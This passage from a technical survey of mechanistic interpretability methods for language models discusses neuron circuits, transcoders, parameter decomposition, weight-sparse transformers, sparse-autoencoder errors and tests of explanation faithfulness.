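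They also traced how the chat version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method returned 257 neurons. They picked by hand 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match those that researchers had found by using cross-layer transcoders on a different model. Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

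These interventions are good evidence that some neurons have a role people can understand. But the explanation leaves out the circuit's other 234 neurons, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons are often the right units, a transcoder should learn features that copy individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for such copies in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

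These models have gated MLPs, so a neuron has two rows of input weights, $w$ for the gate and $v$ for the value. Write $g = w\cdot x$ and $u = v\cdot x$. When $g$ is large, $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$, and the neuron's activation is approximately

$$g\,u = \tfrac14\big[(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2\big].$$

A large positive activation therefore needs an input along $w+v$, and a large negative one needs an input along $w-v$. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two features, one for each sign. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder matches one of these two directions and its decoder matches the same neuron's output vector, both with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. This threshold is demanding, since the best match between a random direction and one layer's 20,480 signed neurons in Gemma 3 4B would have a similarity of about 0.08.

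The table shows how common neuron features were two thirds of the way through some of the models.

| Model | Share of all transcoder features | Share of feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 8.0% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32,000 features) | 39.4% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (cross-layer transcoder) | 13.0% | 38.0% |

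Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but account for more than half of the activations in most of these transcoders, because they are active much more often than other features. Their share rises in the larger Gemma models partly because those models have more neurons to match, while the transcoders stay the same width. The early layers of Gemma 3 4B have almost no neuron features.

Neuron features also account for nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the MLP's Jacobian. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. It stayed the same when Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the neuron features, and fell to about 0.05 when they kept only the other features. This comparison covers only small changes in the input, and they did not test larger interventions.

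They then trained pairs of transcoders on this layer, identical except for their random starting weights. When each transcoder had 32,000 features, 9,800 of them had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. When each had a million features, only 22,000 had a match, and slightly fewer than half of those were neuron features.

The training procedure explains some of this instability. In one of the two procedures that Shabalin and Piotrowski used, features that did not match neurons stayed close to their random starting directions. When they started the encoders at neuron directions, the share of features whose encoder had a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and the transcoder reached the same loss. Many different dictionaries can therefore reconstruct the MLP equally well, and the number of neuron features in each depends partly on where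 training began.

### Pruned neurons against transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski also replaced the MLP with a pruned version that keeps only the most active neurons for each token (typically about 50) and sets the rest to zero. In Gemma 3 4B, the error in the pruned MLP's output was larger than the variance of the original output, so a constant guess would have done better. They then trained one linear map to correct the pruned output. Across models, this corrected version kept the model's predictions closer to the original's than transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence, but its error in the MLP's output was still much higher.

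Transcoders reconstruct the MLP's output better, while pruned neurons better preserve the model's behavior. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn lowers the reconstruction error without mattering for the model's behavior. That is plausible, but the comparison gives the neurons an advantage, because the linear map was trained partly to reduce the KL divergence and the transcoders got no matching adjustment. At the sparsity levels researchers normally use, the Gemma Scope transcoders beat neurons on another measure, the share of an attribution graph that runs through features instead of error nodes.

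Neurons also had mixed results on tests of meaning. They were about as coherent as transcoder features at their highest activations, but noticeably less coherent over the full range. On 113 classification tasks, the best neurons detected the target concept at least as well as the best transcoder features. But transcoders were far better at representing specific two-word phrases. For 1,500 such phrases, the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the phrase 76% of the time, but for neurons it almost never did.

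Transcoder features improved on neurons in one of two case studies. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, organized by Fourier periods like the neurons in the small modular-addition networks. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that copied these neurons, so the transcoder added nothing essential. Removing the features' contributions cut accuracy on addition from 94% to 31%. But when Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", the active neurons in one layer were three polysemantic ones, and transcoder features that each combined two to four neurons represented "red" more cleanly. The premise that neurons are interpretable enough thus holds best for strong activations in later layers, and worst for early layers and rare, specific concepts.

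### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition takes neither neurons nor learned activation features as its units. It splits the weights themselves. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from a team led by Goodfire, an interpretability company, writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c\,v_c^{\top} + \Delta.$$

Component $c$ reads the input along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. This resembles the sum of singular vectors, with two differences. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, and training chooses them by their effect on the network's final output. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, and a penalty keeps it small.

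A separate network learns to give each component a score $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token position, predicting how important the component is there. The training procedure then multiplies each component by a factor $m_c$ anywhere between $g_c$ and 1. A component with a score of 1 has to stay, while one with a score of 0 can be removed wholly, partly or not at all. The output should hardly change whichever factors are used. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the procedure tests random ones and also searches for those that change the output most. Another penalty pushes the scores down, so that each input needs few components.

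The adversarial search rules out explanations that work only when all other components are removed. Suppose two components add 5 and −5 to the same score. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant components together would discard them. The adversarial search would find that removing only one changes the score by 5. It also rules out a lookup table in which every training input has its own component that produces the right output. Such a table passes the simple removal test but fails when components meant for other inputs are partly switched back on.

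The modified matrices go back into the same network, which keeps its original nonlinearities (the activation function, softmax and normalization), so every combination of components is a possible setting of the original model's weights. A transcoder, by contrast, replaces GELU with its own features.

This does not remove the problem of the basis, however. The values entering an MLP's neurons are $\sum_c (v_c\cdot x)\,u_c$, and each $u_c$ can spread over many neurons. If two components wrote along the 45-degree directions of the two-neuron ReLU layer, their joint effect would follow the same four-case rule as before. The method helps only if few of the components needed on an input share neurons. In a preliminary measurement, most pairs of components had little overlap, which is encouraging. But a small group that was almost always active overlapped with nearly all the others, and one of the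 four layers had many more interactions than the rest. The researchers call this measure crude, and say that their graphs show how strongly components influence one another but not the functions that connect them.

They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 available components, about 10,000 were in use, and an average of 205 were needed for each token.

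| Components kept | Loss on new text |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All components, without $\Delta$ | 2.72 |
| Unimportant ones randomly reduced | 2.84 |
| Only those with a score above 0 | 2.94 |

The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. Robustness to the adversarial search was limited. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps but 25 after 160, so removing some sets of "unimportant" components destroys the model's predictions. The researchers want more robustness than this, but not complete robustness, because a strong enough search can also exploit random interference between components that play no real part.

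The components had about the same interpretability scores as transcoder features. The number of components in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the number available increased eightfold, whereas larger transcoder dictionaries continued to fill with narrower features. At equal sparsity, the decomposition raised the model's loss less than transcoders did, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained all the methods on the same objectives.

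They also edited the model by hand, changing what one component writes so that the model would complete emoticons such as ":)" with the letter "o" instead. They chose this task because a few components seemed to deal only with emoticons. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer.

One of their circuits shows that simple removal can mislead. Given "< u , v", the full model predicts ">" with probability 0.55. Removing a few components in an early attention layer lowers this to 0.015. But removing the same components from a circuit that had already lost everything unimportant left the probability at almost 1. A circuit of 14 components also predicted ">" correctly but failed the adversarial test. This matters for neuron circuits too, because Arora and colleagues set all the other neurons to their average values at once. They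 rank neurons by attribution instead of searching for the set that gives the best output, so such accidents are less likely but still possible.

### Training a model with few connections

One can train a model to have simple parts instead of looking for them in an ordinary model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), using transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

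Weight sparsity also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, because rotating the stream would replace the zeros in the weight matrices with small nonzero numbers. Each neuron reads from and writes to only a few of the stream's coordinates.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of units that could do the task with all other units fixed at their average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss. The quotation circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies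 the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

The researchers also used another circuit to make a prediction about the whole model. In this circuit, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier tokens, and a later attention head compares the average with a threshold, which determines how many brackets close the list. If this is right, a long enough nested list should dilute the signal and cause the model to close the list with one bracket instead of two. The model with nothing removed did make this mistake on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

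The main obstacle is that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match frontier models. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units. To study ordinary models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with maps that translate its activations into those of an ordinary one. When they changed the "quote type" signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. They describe this result as preliminary.

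A later replication, on small models trained on short stories, also found that weight-sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But it gave several reasons to doubt that the circuits show what the models really do:

- The search found a circuit of about 30 units for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10.
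- In one circuit for the sensible version, an attention head spread its attention evenly over all tokens, whereas in the full model the same head attends to the name.
- One model chose between "him" and "her" correctly in 81% of sentences where both people had the same gender. Many circuits found using only sentences with one man and one woman got almost none of these right, so they must have used a different rule from the model's.

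The replication set deleted units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Using zero gives smaller circuits, but they may be less faithful. The replication's results count against the search for small circuits, not against sparse training itself. The objection does not apply to the bracket prediction, because Gao and colleagues confirmed it on the complete model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits, and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be interpreted individually, unlike those in ordinary models.

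### Scoring methods against known neurons

The small language model that Korznikov and colleagues used to test a transcoder has sparse activations instead of sparse weights. Only eight neurons in each MLP are active on any token. To test how well the neurons can be explained, another language model described each one and then used the description to predict when it would be active. These predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model, compared with 61% for an ordinary model with the same loss and 67% for one with the same width. For 14 of 15 prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough to reproduce the sparse model's prediction, and the median circuit had 12.

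Because the neurons are known and mostly readable, they can be used to check methods for finding a model's features. The layer's output is exactly a sum of eight known vectors, which matches the assumption behind sparse autoencoders. But the autoencoder recovered these vectors less closely than the transcoder did, even when Korznikov and colleagues changed the number of active features or the method of enforcing sparsity. They suggest that an autoencoder can reconstruct the output with directions the layer does not use, while a transcoder must also reproduce how the output depends on the input.

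They also used the model to test the case against neurons, by training an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Its normalized error was 0.078. Most of the signal from each sparse neuron went to about 20 neurons in the smaller layer, and each neuron in the smaller layer mixed signals from about 150 sparse neurons. One combined parts of the body, verbs after "they", the words that follow "together", and expressions of time. An explanation of this layer in the neuron basis would be exact but almost unreadable. Because the smaller layer was trained to imitate a sparse one, the experiment shows that compression can produce such mixtures, but not to what extent the neurons of ordinary language models form this way.

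## Counting the error and testing the explanation

An exact description in the neuron basis can be unreadable, and readable descriptions nearly always leave something out. An evaluation can measure how large the resulting error is, how it grows or shrinks as it passes through later layers, and how large it gets on the worst input. It can also test whether the explanation still predicts what happens when someone changes the network's activations. A single score usually covers only one of these four criteria, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

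### Error nodes and exact matches

An error node adds back whatever part of an MLP's output the transcoder missed, so the corrected output matches the original no matter what the transcoder predicts. This holds even for a transcoder that always outputs zero, because its error node contains the MLP's whole output. *DifFRACT*, the study of an image generator, notes that none of its substitutions changes the output on the traced input. Such a match is not evidence for the explanation, and the same is true of the match with Golden's frozen matrices.

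The error node's correction is guaranteed to be exact only for the input at which the error was measured. Suppose the layer computes $2x$ and the transcoder computes $1.5x$. At $x = 2$ the outputs are 4 and 3, so the error node is 1, and the corrected transcoder computes $1.5x + 1$. This is exact at $x = 2$, but it gives 5.5 instead of 6 at $x = 3$ and 1 instead of 0 at $x = 0$.

Error nodes are still useful, because they give later features the input they had in the original model. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) keeps the error term for a similar reason when it edits features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The edit is then a small addition to the original activation, and the SAE's imperfect reconstruction does not reduce the model's performance.

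But an error node has no incoming edges, so tracing stops there. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user asks for password-stealing malware in scrambled spelling and the model refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal features got their input. The local replacement model would match the original model exactly on this prompt too.

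### The size of the residual

Ameisen and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for their 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features and 235 active per token had an error of 21.7%. If these are squared errors, as in the training loss, the typical error is 34% as large as the typical variation in the MLP outputs for the first model and 47% as large for the second.

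Reconstruction error does not show how much the model's predictions suffer. A common measure of this is the share of loss recovered:

$$\frac{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{replaced}}}{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{deleted}}$ is the model's loss when the activation is removed, and $L_{\text{replaced}}$ is its loss when the reconstruction is used instead. If the original loss is 3, and it rises to 12 with deletion and to 3.5 with the reconstruction, the score is 94%. The score is high only because deletion raises the loss so much, but an increase of 0.5 is large for a language model. In the parameter decomposition of the previous section, an increase of 0.23 returned the model to the loss it had after about 12% of its training.

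The drop in performance is more informative when expressed as an equivalent loss of training compute. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding that SAE reconstruction errors can reduce performance as much as cutting a model's pretraining compute to 10% of the original amount.

### What the residual contains

In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether the residual behaves like random noise, which researchers might reasonably ignore. He replaced activations in GPT-2 with their SAE reconstructions, then with random points at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions significantly more, so Gurnee called the errors pathological.

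The comparison depends on how the random vector is chosen. Suppose later layers respond to only 192 of 768 directions. A random vector of length 1 has a component of length about 0.5 in those directions, while an error of length 1 that lies entirely within them has a component of length 1. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of this component's length, so the error would increase it about four times as much as the random vector. The error would look pathological only because later layers don't respond to most of the random vector.

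*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) confirmed Gurnee's result and repeated the test with random directions that follow the statistics of real activations. The gap mostly shrank, nearly vanishing in layer 6, but it varied considerably between layers. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found that reconstructions behave much like real activations. It moved an activation step by step toward a target and recorded where the model's response was steepest. On average, this was at step 41.1 for real targets, 41.5 for their reconstructions and 52.5 for random targets. SAE errors therefore seem about as harmful as other realistic changes of the same size, which is still a reason to count them.

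In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) asked how much of an SAE's error comes from features it has not yet learned. Suppose an activation is $x = f_1d_1 + f_2d_2$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and the dictionary contains only $d_1$. The error is $f_2d_2 = d_2d_2^{\top}x$, which is a linear function of the activation. Errors made by the encoder can be nonlinear. If the SAE drops a feature whenever its strength is below 0.5, the error is 0.3 at a strength of 0.3 and zero at a strength of 0.6.

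They fitted a linear map from the activation to the error vector for SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, and tested it on held-out activations. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. The reconstructions were about 10% too short, which could account for part of this, but the predicted errors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activations, so the map was doing more than correcting length.

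Engels and colleagues call the remainder "nonlinear error". The name describes how the error depends on the activation vector, and does not imply that the model's activation functions caused it. In the middle layers they studied, widening the SAEs while keeping the number of active features the same shrank the linear part of the error but left the nonlinear part roughly constant. If this continues, wider SAEs will learn more of the missing features but still leave a fixed amount of nonlinear error. At some other layers the nonlinear part also shrank somewhat, so the pattern may not be general.

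Several tests suggest that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ slightly. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part separately, the SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear part and 59% for the nonlinear part. Features from the linear part scored about five percentage points higher for interpretability. Both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size.

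They also tried to reduce the nonlinear error. Using a more powerful method to choose feature strengths with the same dictionary lowered the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. This is evidence that encoder mistakes are not its main source. SAE features from the preceding attention layer, MLP and residual stream each predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error. Wider SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as narrower ones, which again suggests that the failures are systematic.

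*What is the functional role of SAE errors?* examined circuits of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B for subject–verb agreement across a relative clause. Removing the error nodes of the residual stream destroyed the model's performance on the task. The features alone were therefore not enough, but this result doesn't show what the errors contained. They might carry grammatical information that the dictionary lacks, or removing them might push the activations so far from their usual values that later layers stop working properly.

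### How errors accumulate

Let $h_\ell$ be the original model's state after layer ℓ, and let $E_\ell$ be the distance between it and the state of a model with replaced layers. Suppose each replaced layer adds a new error of at most ε. Suppose also that a layer can magnify an existing difference between two states by at most a factor $g$, the gain. Then

$$E_{\ell+1} \le g\,E_\ell + \varepsilon.$$

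If the two models start in the same state, repeating this for $L$ layers gives

$$E_L \le \varepsilon\,(1 + g + g^2 + \dots + g^{L-1}).$$

If each layer adds an error of at most 0.1 and magnifies the error it receives by at most 1.5, the error after the first layer is at most 0.1. The second layer can magnify this to 0.15 and add 0.1, for a total of 0.25. The third can magnify that to 0.375 and add 0.1, for a total of 0.475, or 0.1(1 + 1.5 + 2.25).

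This bound assumes that all the errors point in the same direction. If they are perpendicular to one another, the squares of their lengths add instead, and the total after three layers is $0.1\sqrt{1 + 1.5^2 + 1.5^4}$, or 0.29, even if every layer magnifies them by the full 1.5. The table extends both calculations to the 17 MLPs of the 18-layer model, still with invented errors and gains.

| Layers replaced | Gain 1, same direction | Gain 1, perpendicular | Gain 1.5, same direction | Gain 1.5, perpendicular |
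|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.475 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 11 | 5.2 |
| 17 | 1.7 | 0.41 | 197 | 88 |

With a gain of 1, partial cancellation reduces the total error by a factor of about four over 17 layers. With a gain of 1.5, it never reduces the error by much more than a factor of two, because the earliest errors grow so large that later ones hardly affect the total. Error accumulates much less when the gain is below 1. At 0.5, the total never exceeds 0.2, however many layers follow.

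Assuming a fixed ε is optimistic for a trained replacement. Ameisen and colleagues trained their CLT only on activations from the original model. In the full replacement model, each layer receives activations that earlier replacements have distorted, which may increase its own error.

This helps explain why their largest replacement model agreed with the 18-layer model on only about half of the test tokens, even though its average reconstruction error was 11.5%. They also made the test deliberately hard by using only tokens that the 18-layer model predicted correctly with a confidence below 80%, which leaves out the many easy ones.

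*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* reports far higher agreement for transcoders on four Qwen 3 models. The most likely next token matched on 97.3% to 98.7% of prompts, and the average KL divergence was between 0.0004 and 0.0026. The test used 150 prompts, 50 for each of three memory tasks, so these percentages correspond to four and two mismatches. The prompts end partway through a fixed answer format, which probably makes the next token easier to predict than in the other test. The paper also does not specify whether the error terms were left out. If they were included, any transcoder should show near-perfect agreement.

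### Completeness and replacement scores

For graphs that include error nodes, the useful quantity is how much of the computation passes through them. Ameisen and colleagues begin by taking the absolute value of every edge, then divide each node's incoming edges by their sum. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

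They then compute two scores, which *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines as follows. Completeness is the share of nodes' incoming edges that come from features or token embeddings instead of error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. Replacement is the share of paths from the embeddings to the output that run entirely through features.

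The replacement score is the probability that a random walk backward from the output ends at an embedding rather than an error node. At each step, the walk follows an incoming edge chosen with probability equal to its share. If every step has a 10% chance of reaching an error node, completeness is 0.90 for a path of any length, but the replacement score is 0.59 after five steps and 0.35 after ten.

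Path length therefore strongly affects the replacement score. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", a CLT had a completeness of 0.80 and separate transcoders for each layer had 0.78, but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. On the earlier prompt about capitals, their paths averaged 2.3 and 3.7 steps. Raising 0.80 and 0.78 to those powers gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the replacement scores. This is only a rough check because the lengths come from a different prompt, but it suggests that most of the CLT's advantage in replacement comes from shorter paths. Some short paths skip steps that the original model takes, as in the Boolean example.

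Making a graph readable reduces completeness further, because nodes that researchers prune count as errors. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Taking absolute values can make the scores misleading. Suppose a node receives +5 and −5 from two features and +1 from an error node. Features supply 10/11 of the total absolute input, or 91%, but their contributions cancel, and the node is active only because of the error. The scores also treat every feature as explained, however poor its label. Ameisen and colleagues name the gap between what researchers think a feature means and what it represents as another major source of error.

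Newer scores with the same names are not always comparable. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes versions used by Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring model features, that count only features a researcher has put into labeled groups. A graph will usually score lower on these, since ungrouped features no longer count as explained. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* tested 300 conversations of two, four or six turns and found that both scores rose with length, so a higher score may reflect the prompt rather than a better dictionary. The paper suggests that longer conversations may spread the computation over more features or reduce the embeddings' share of the influence, but it tests neither idea.

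### The worst input

Average error is a poor measure of error on rare inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations of models to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. Running a model on every input in a finite set proves its exact accuracy on that set. A good explanation should make a shorter proof possible, because it shows which cases don't need to be checked separately.

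Each of 151 small transformers was trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models had one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 adds about 1.24 to its attention score, which multiplies its attention weight relative to the others by about 3.4.

There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. The first shortcut works because attention takes a weighted average. For the input (5, 2, 9, 7), it is enough to check sequences containing only the largest number, the last number and at most one other, such as (5, 5, 9, 7) and (2, 2, 9, 7). If the model is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original input. The number of cases then grows with 64³ instead of 64⁴.

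Shorter proofs also avoid going through triples of numbers. They bound parts of the model separately and assume the worst value for anything the explanation does not specify.

| Proof | Operations, roughly | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences of at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Avoid triples, using knowledge of how the parts vary together | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
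| The same, plus simpler approximations of two components | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Avoid triples without that knowledge | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Knowing how the parts of a model vary together can improve the bound. Suppose one part contributes $y$ to a score and another contributes $-y$, where $y$ is 0 or 10. The sum is always 0. But if we take the lowest value of each part separately, we get 0 and −10, so we can guarantee only −10. If we first move the shared variation into one part, the contributions cancel and we get the correct bound of 0.

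The same approach fails when the errors have no known structure. In these models, the matrix that determines attention scores is almost rank one. Its largest singular value is about 7,800 and the next is about 13, so its largest component approximates it very accurately. But the matrix is a product of four matrices. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the four separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

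The reason is the same as for errors that build up over layers. The sum of 10,000 unrelated errors of size 0.001 is typically about 0.1 if their signs are random, but 10 if all the signs agree. A proof has to allow for 10 unless it shows that the errors partly cancel, and for unstructured noise there may be no shorter way to show this than adding up all the terms. This is also why the bounds for modular addition were loose.

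*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends grading explanations with compact proofs, because the length of the proof reflects the explanation's simplicity and the tightness of the bound reflects its accuracy. Gross and colleagues found some support for this: among proofs of the same length that used the rank-one approximation, the bound was usually tighter for models whose matrix was closer to rank one. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, closeness to rank one accounted for 41% of the variation between models. However, the evidence comes from models without MLPs or normalization, and a loose bound can mean either that the explanation is poor or that nobody has found a short way to rule out an unlikely coincidence.

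Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing the worst-case standard to "typical-case heuristic guarantees", referring to a 2022 proposal by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu that builds on the presumption that quantities are independent. In the example of 10,000 errors, presuming independence would give an estimate of about 0.1 instead of a bound of 10, but the estimate could be wrong on inputs where the errors line up. An adversarial search, like the one in the parameter decomposition, partly addresses this problem by looking for bad cases directly. The largest error it finds is only a lower bound on the worst case, so unlike a proof, the search can't guarantee that the error stays below a given limit.

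### Predicting the effect of a change

An explanation in which feature A activates feature B should predict how removing A changes B. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on 20 prompts by deleting each feature in the graph in turn and recording the activations of the features after it. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. The graph is a fairly good guide to which effects are large, but a rank correlation does not test whether it predicts their size, and this comparison ignored their sign.

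The graph and the experiment also agree partly by construction. With attention frozen, a feature's direct effect on a later feature is a dot product between fixed vectors, and the experiment measures nearly the same dot product. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the real test is whether the graph predicts indirect effects. If feature A excites B and B excites C, removing A lowers B almost automatically but might not lower C.

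They also made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, and compared the resulting shifts in later layers' activations. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. At that cosine similarity, even perfect rescaling leaves a squared error of $1 - 0.8^2$, or 0.36, so most of the error at that layer comes from a difference in direction.

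The agreement became much worse over further layers. The directions of the movements diverged gradually, but their sizes could be severely wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization divisors are the cause, because in the original model a larger activation also increases the divisor, which limits the activation's effect. They froze the attention patterns in both models, so the comparison leaves out any error from attention.

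Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better but did slightly worse on this test, which suggests that lower reconstruction error does not guarantee mechanistic faithfulness. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuits may be accurate at a very coarse level. This is consistent with their successful case studies, in which they usually changed whole groups of features, often by more than switching them off, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

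### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Even a successful intervention can be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patching along a single direction $v$ of length one. Take a prompt B, and replace only the part of its activation along $v$ with the corresponding part from another prompt A:

$$x_B' = x_B + \big(v\cdot x_A - v\cdot x_B\big)\,v.$$

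The model may then behave as though a property of the prompt had changed from B's value to A's, even if $v$ does not represent that property. This can happen when $v$ combines two unrelated directions. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected, because the activation along it differs between the prompts but affects nothing later in the network. They call the second dormant, because the activation along it could change the output but is the same on both prompts.

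Let the first coordinate of an activation be its component along the disconnected direction and the second its component along the dormant one. Suppose prompt A gives (1, 0) and prompt B gives (−1, 0). Patching from A into B along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$ adds (1, 1) to B's activation, which becomes (0, 1). The output changes because the dormant coordinate is now 1, even though that coordinate was 0 on both prompts and so did not distinguish them. Replacing B's whole activation with A's gives (1, 0), which leaves the dormant coordinate at 0 and the output unchanged.

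MLPs have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 neuron activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 perpendicular directions in the neurons' space have no effect on the layer's output. Activations along these directions can still differ between prompts. A search over all rotated directions for the one with the largest effect can easily find a combination of the two kinds.

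Makelov and colleagues found such a case on the indirect-object task. They used gradient descent to find a direction in one MLP's neuron activations that seemed to represent the position of a name in the sentence, but earlier work had shown that this MLP contributes almost nothing to the task. They also connect the problem to fact editing, where a small change to a weight matrix can make a model output a new fact by activating a dormant direction, even if the matrix did not store the old fact. This may explain why others had found that such edits also work in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

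One objection is that the direction may be real. The same numbers fit a description in which the layer represents the property along two directions, $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$, whose effects on the output normally cancel. Patching only one of them removes the cancellation. Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent and that a network could work this way. They consider this implausible as a general account because their results suggest that nearly every MLP between two components that communicate a property would have to contain such a canceling pair. The choice of description may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output, but the patch is misleading for someone who wants to know how the model normally produces it, because the layer as a whole has no effect on the output.

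The example suggests patching the two parts of the direction separately as a check. Patching the disconnected part changes the activation but not the output. Patching the dormant part changes nothing, since both prompts have the same value there. If a direction works only when the parts are combined, its effect probably comes from a pathway the model was not using. Makelov and colleagues also argue that the residual stream is less prone to this problem. They found a direction there for the same position information, and supported it with experiments on how the model computes and uses the signal, as well as on the direction's effect on the output.

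This check is still needed when an explanation is tested on new inputs. Such tests revealed that some small circuits fail on sentences about two people of the same gender, and that some nonlinear maps fail on unfamiliar names. But the misleading patch will also work on new prompts if the disconnected part of the direction still differs between them and the dormant part still doesn't.
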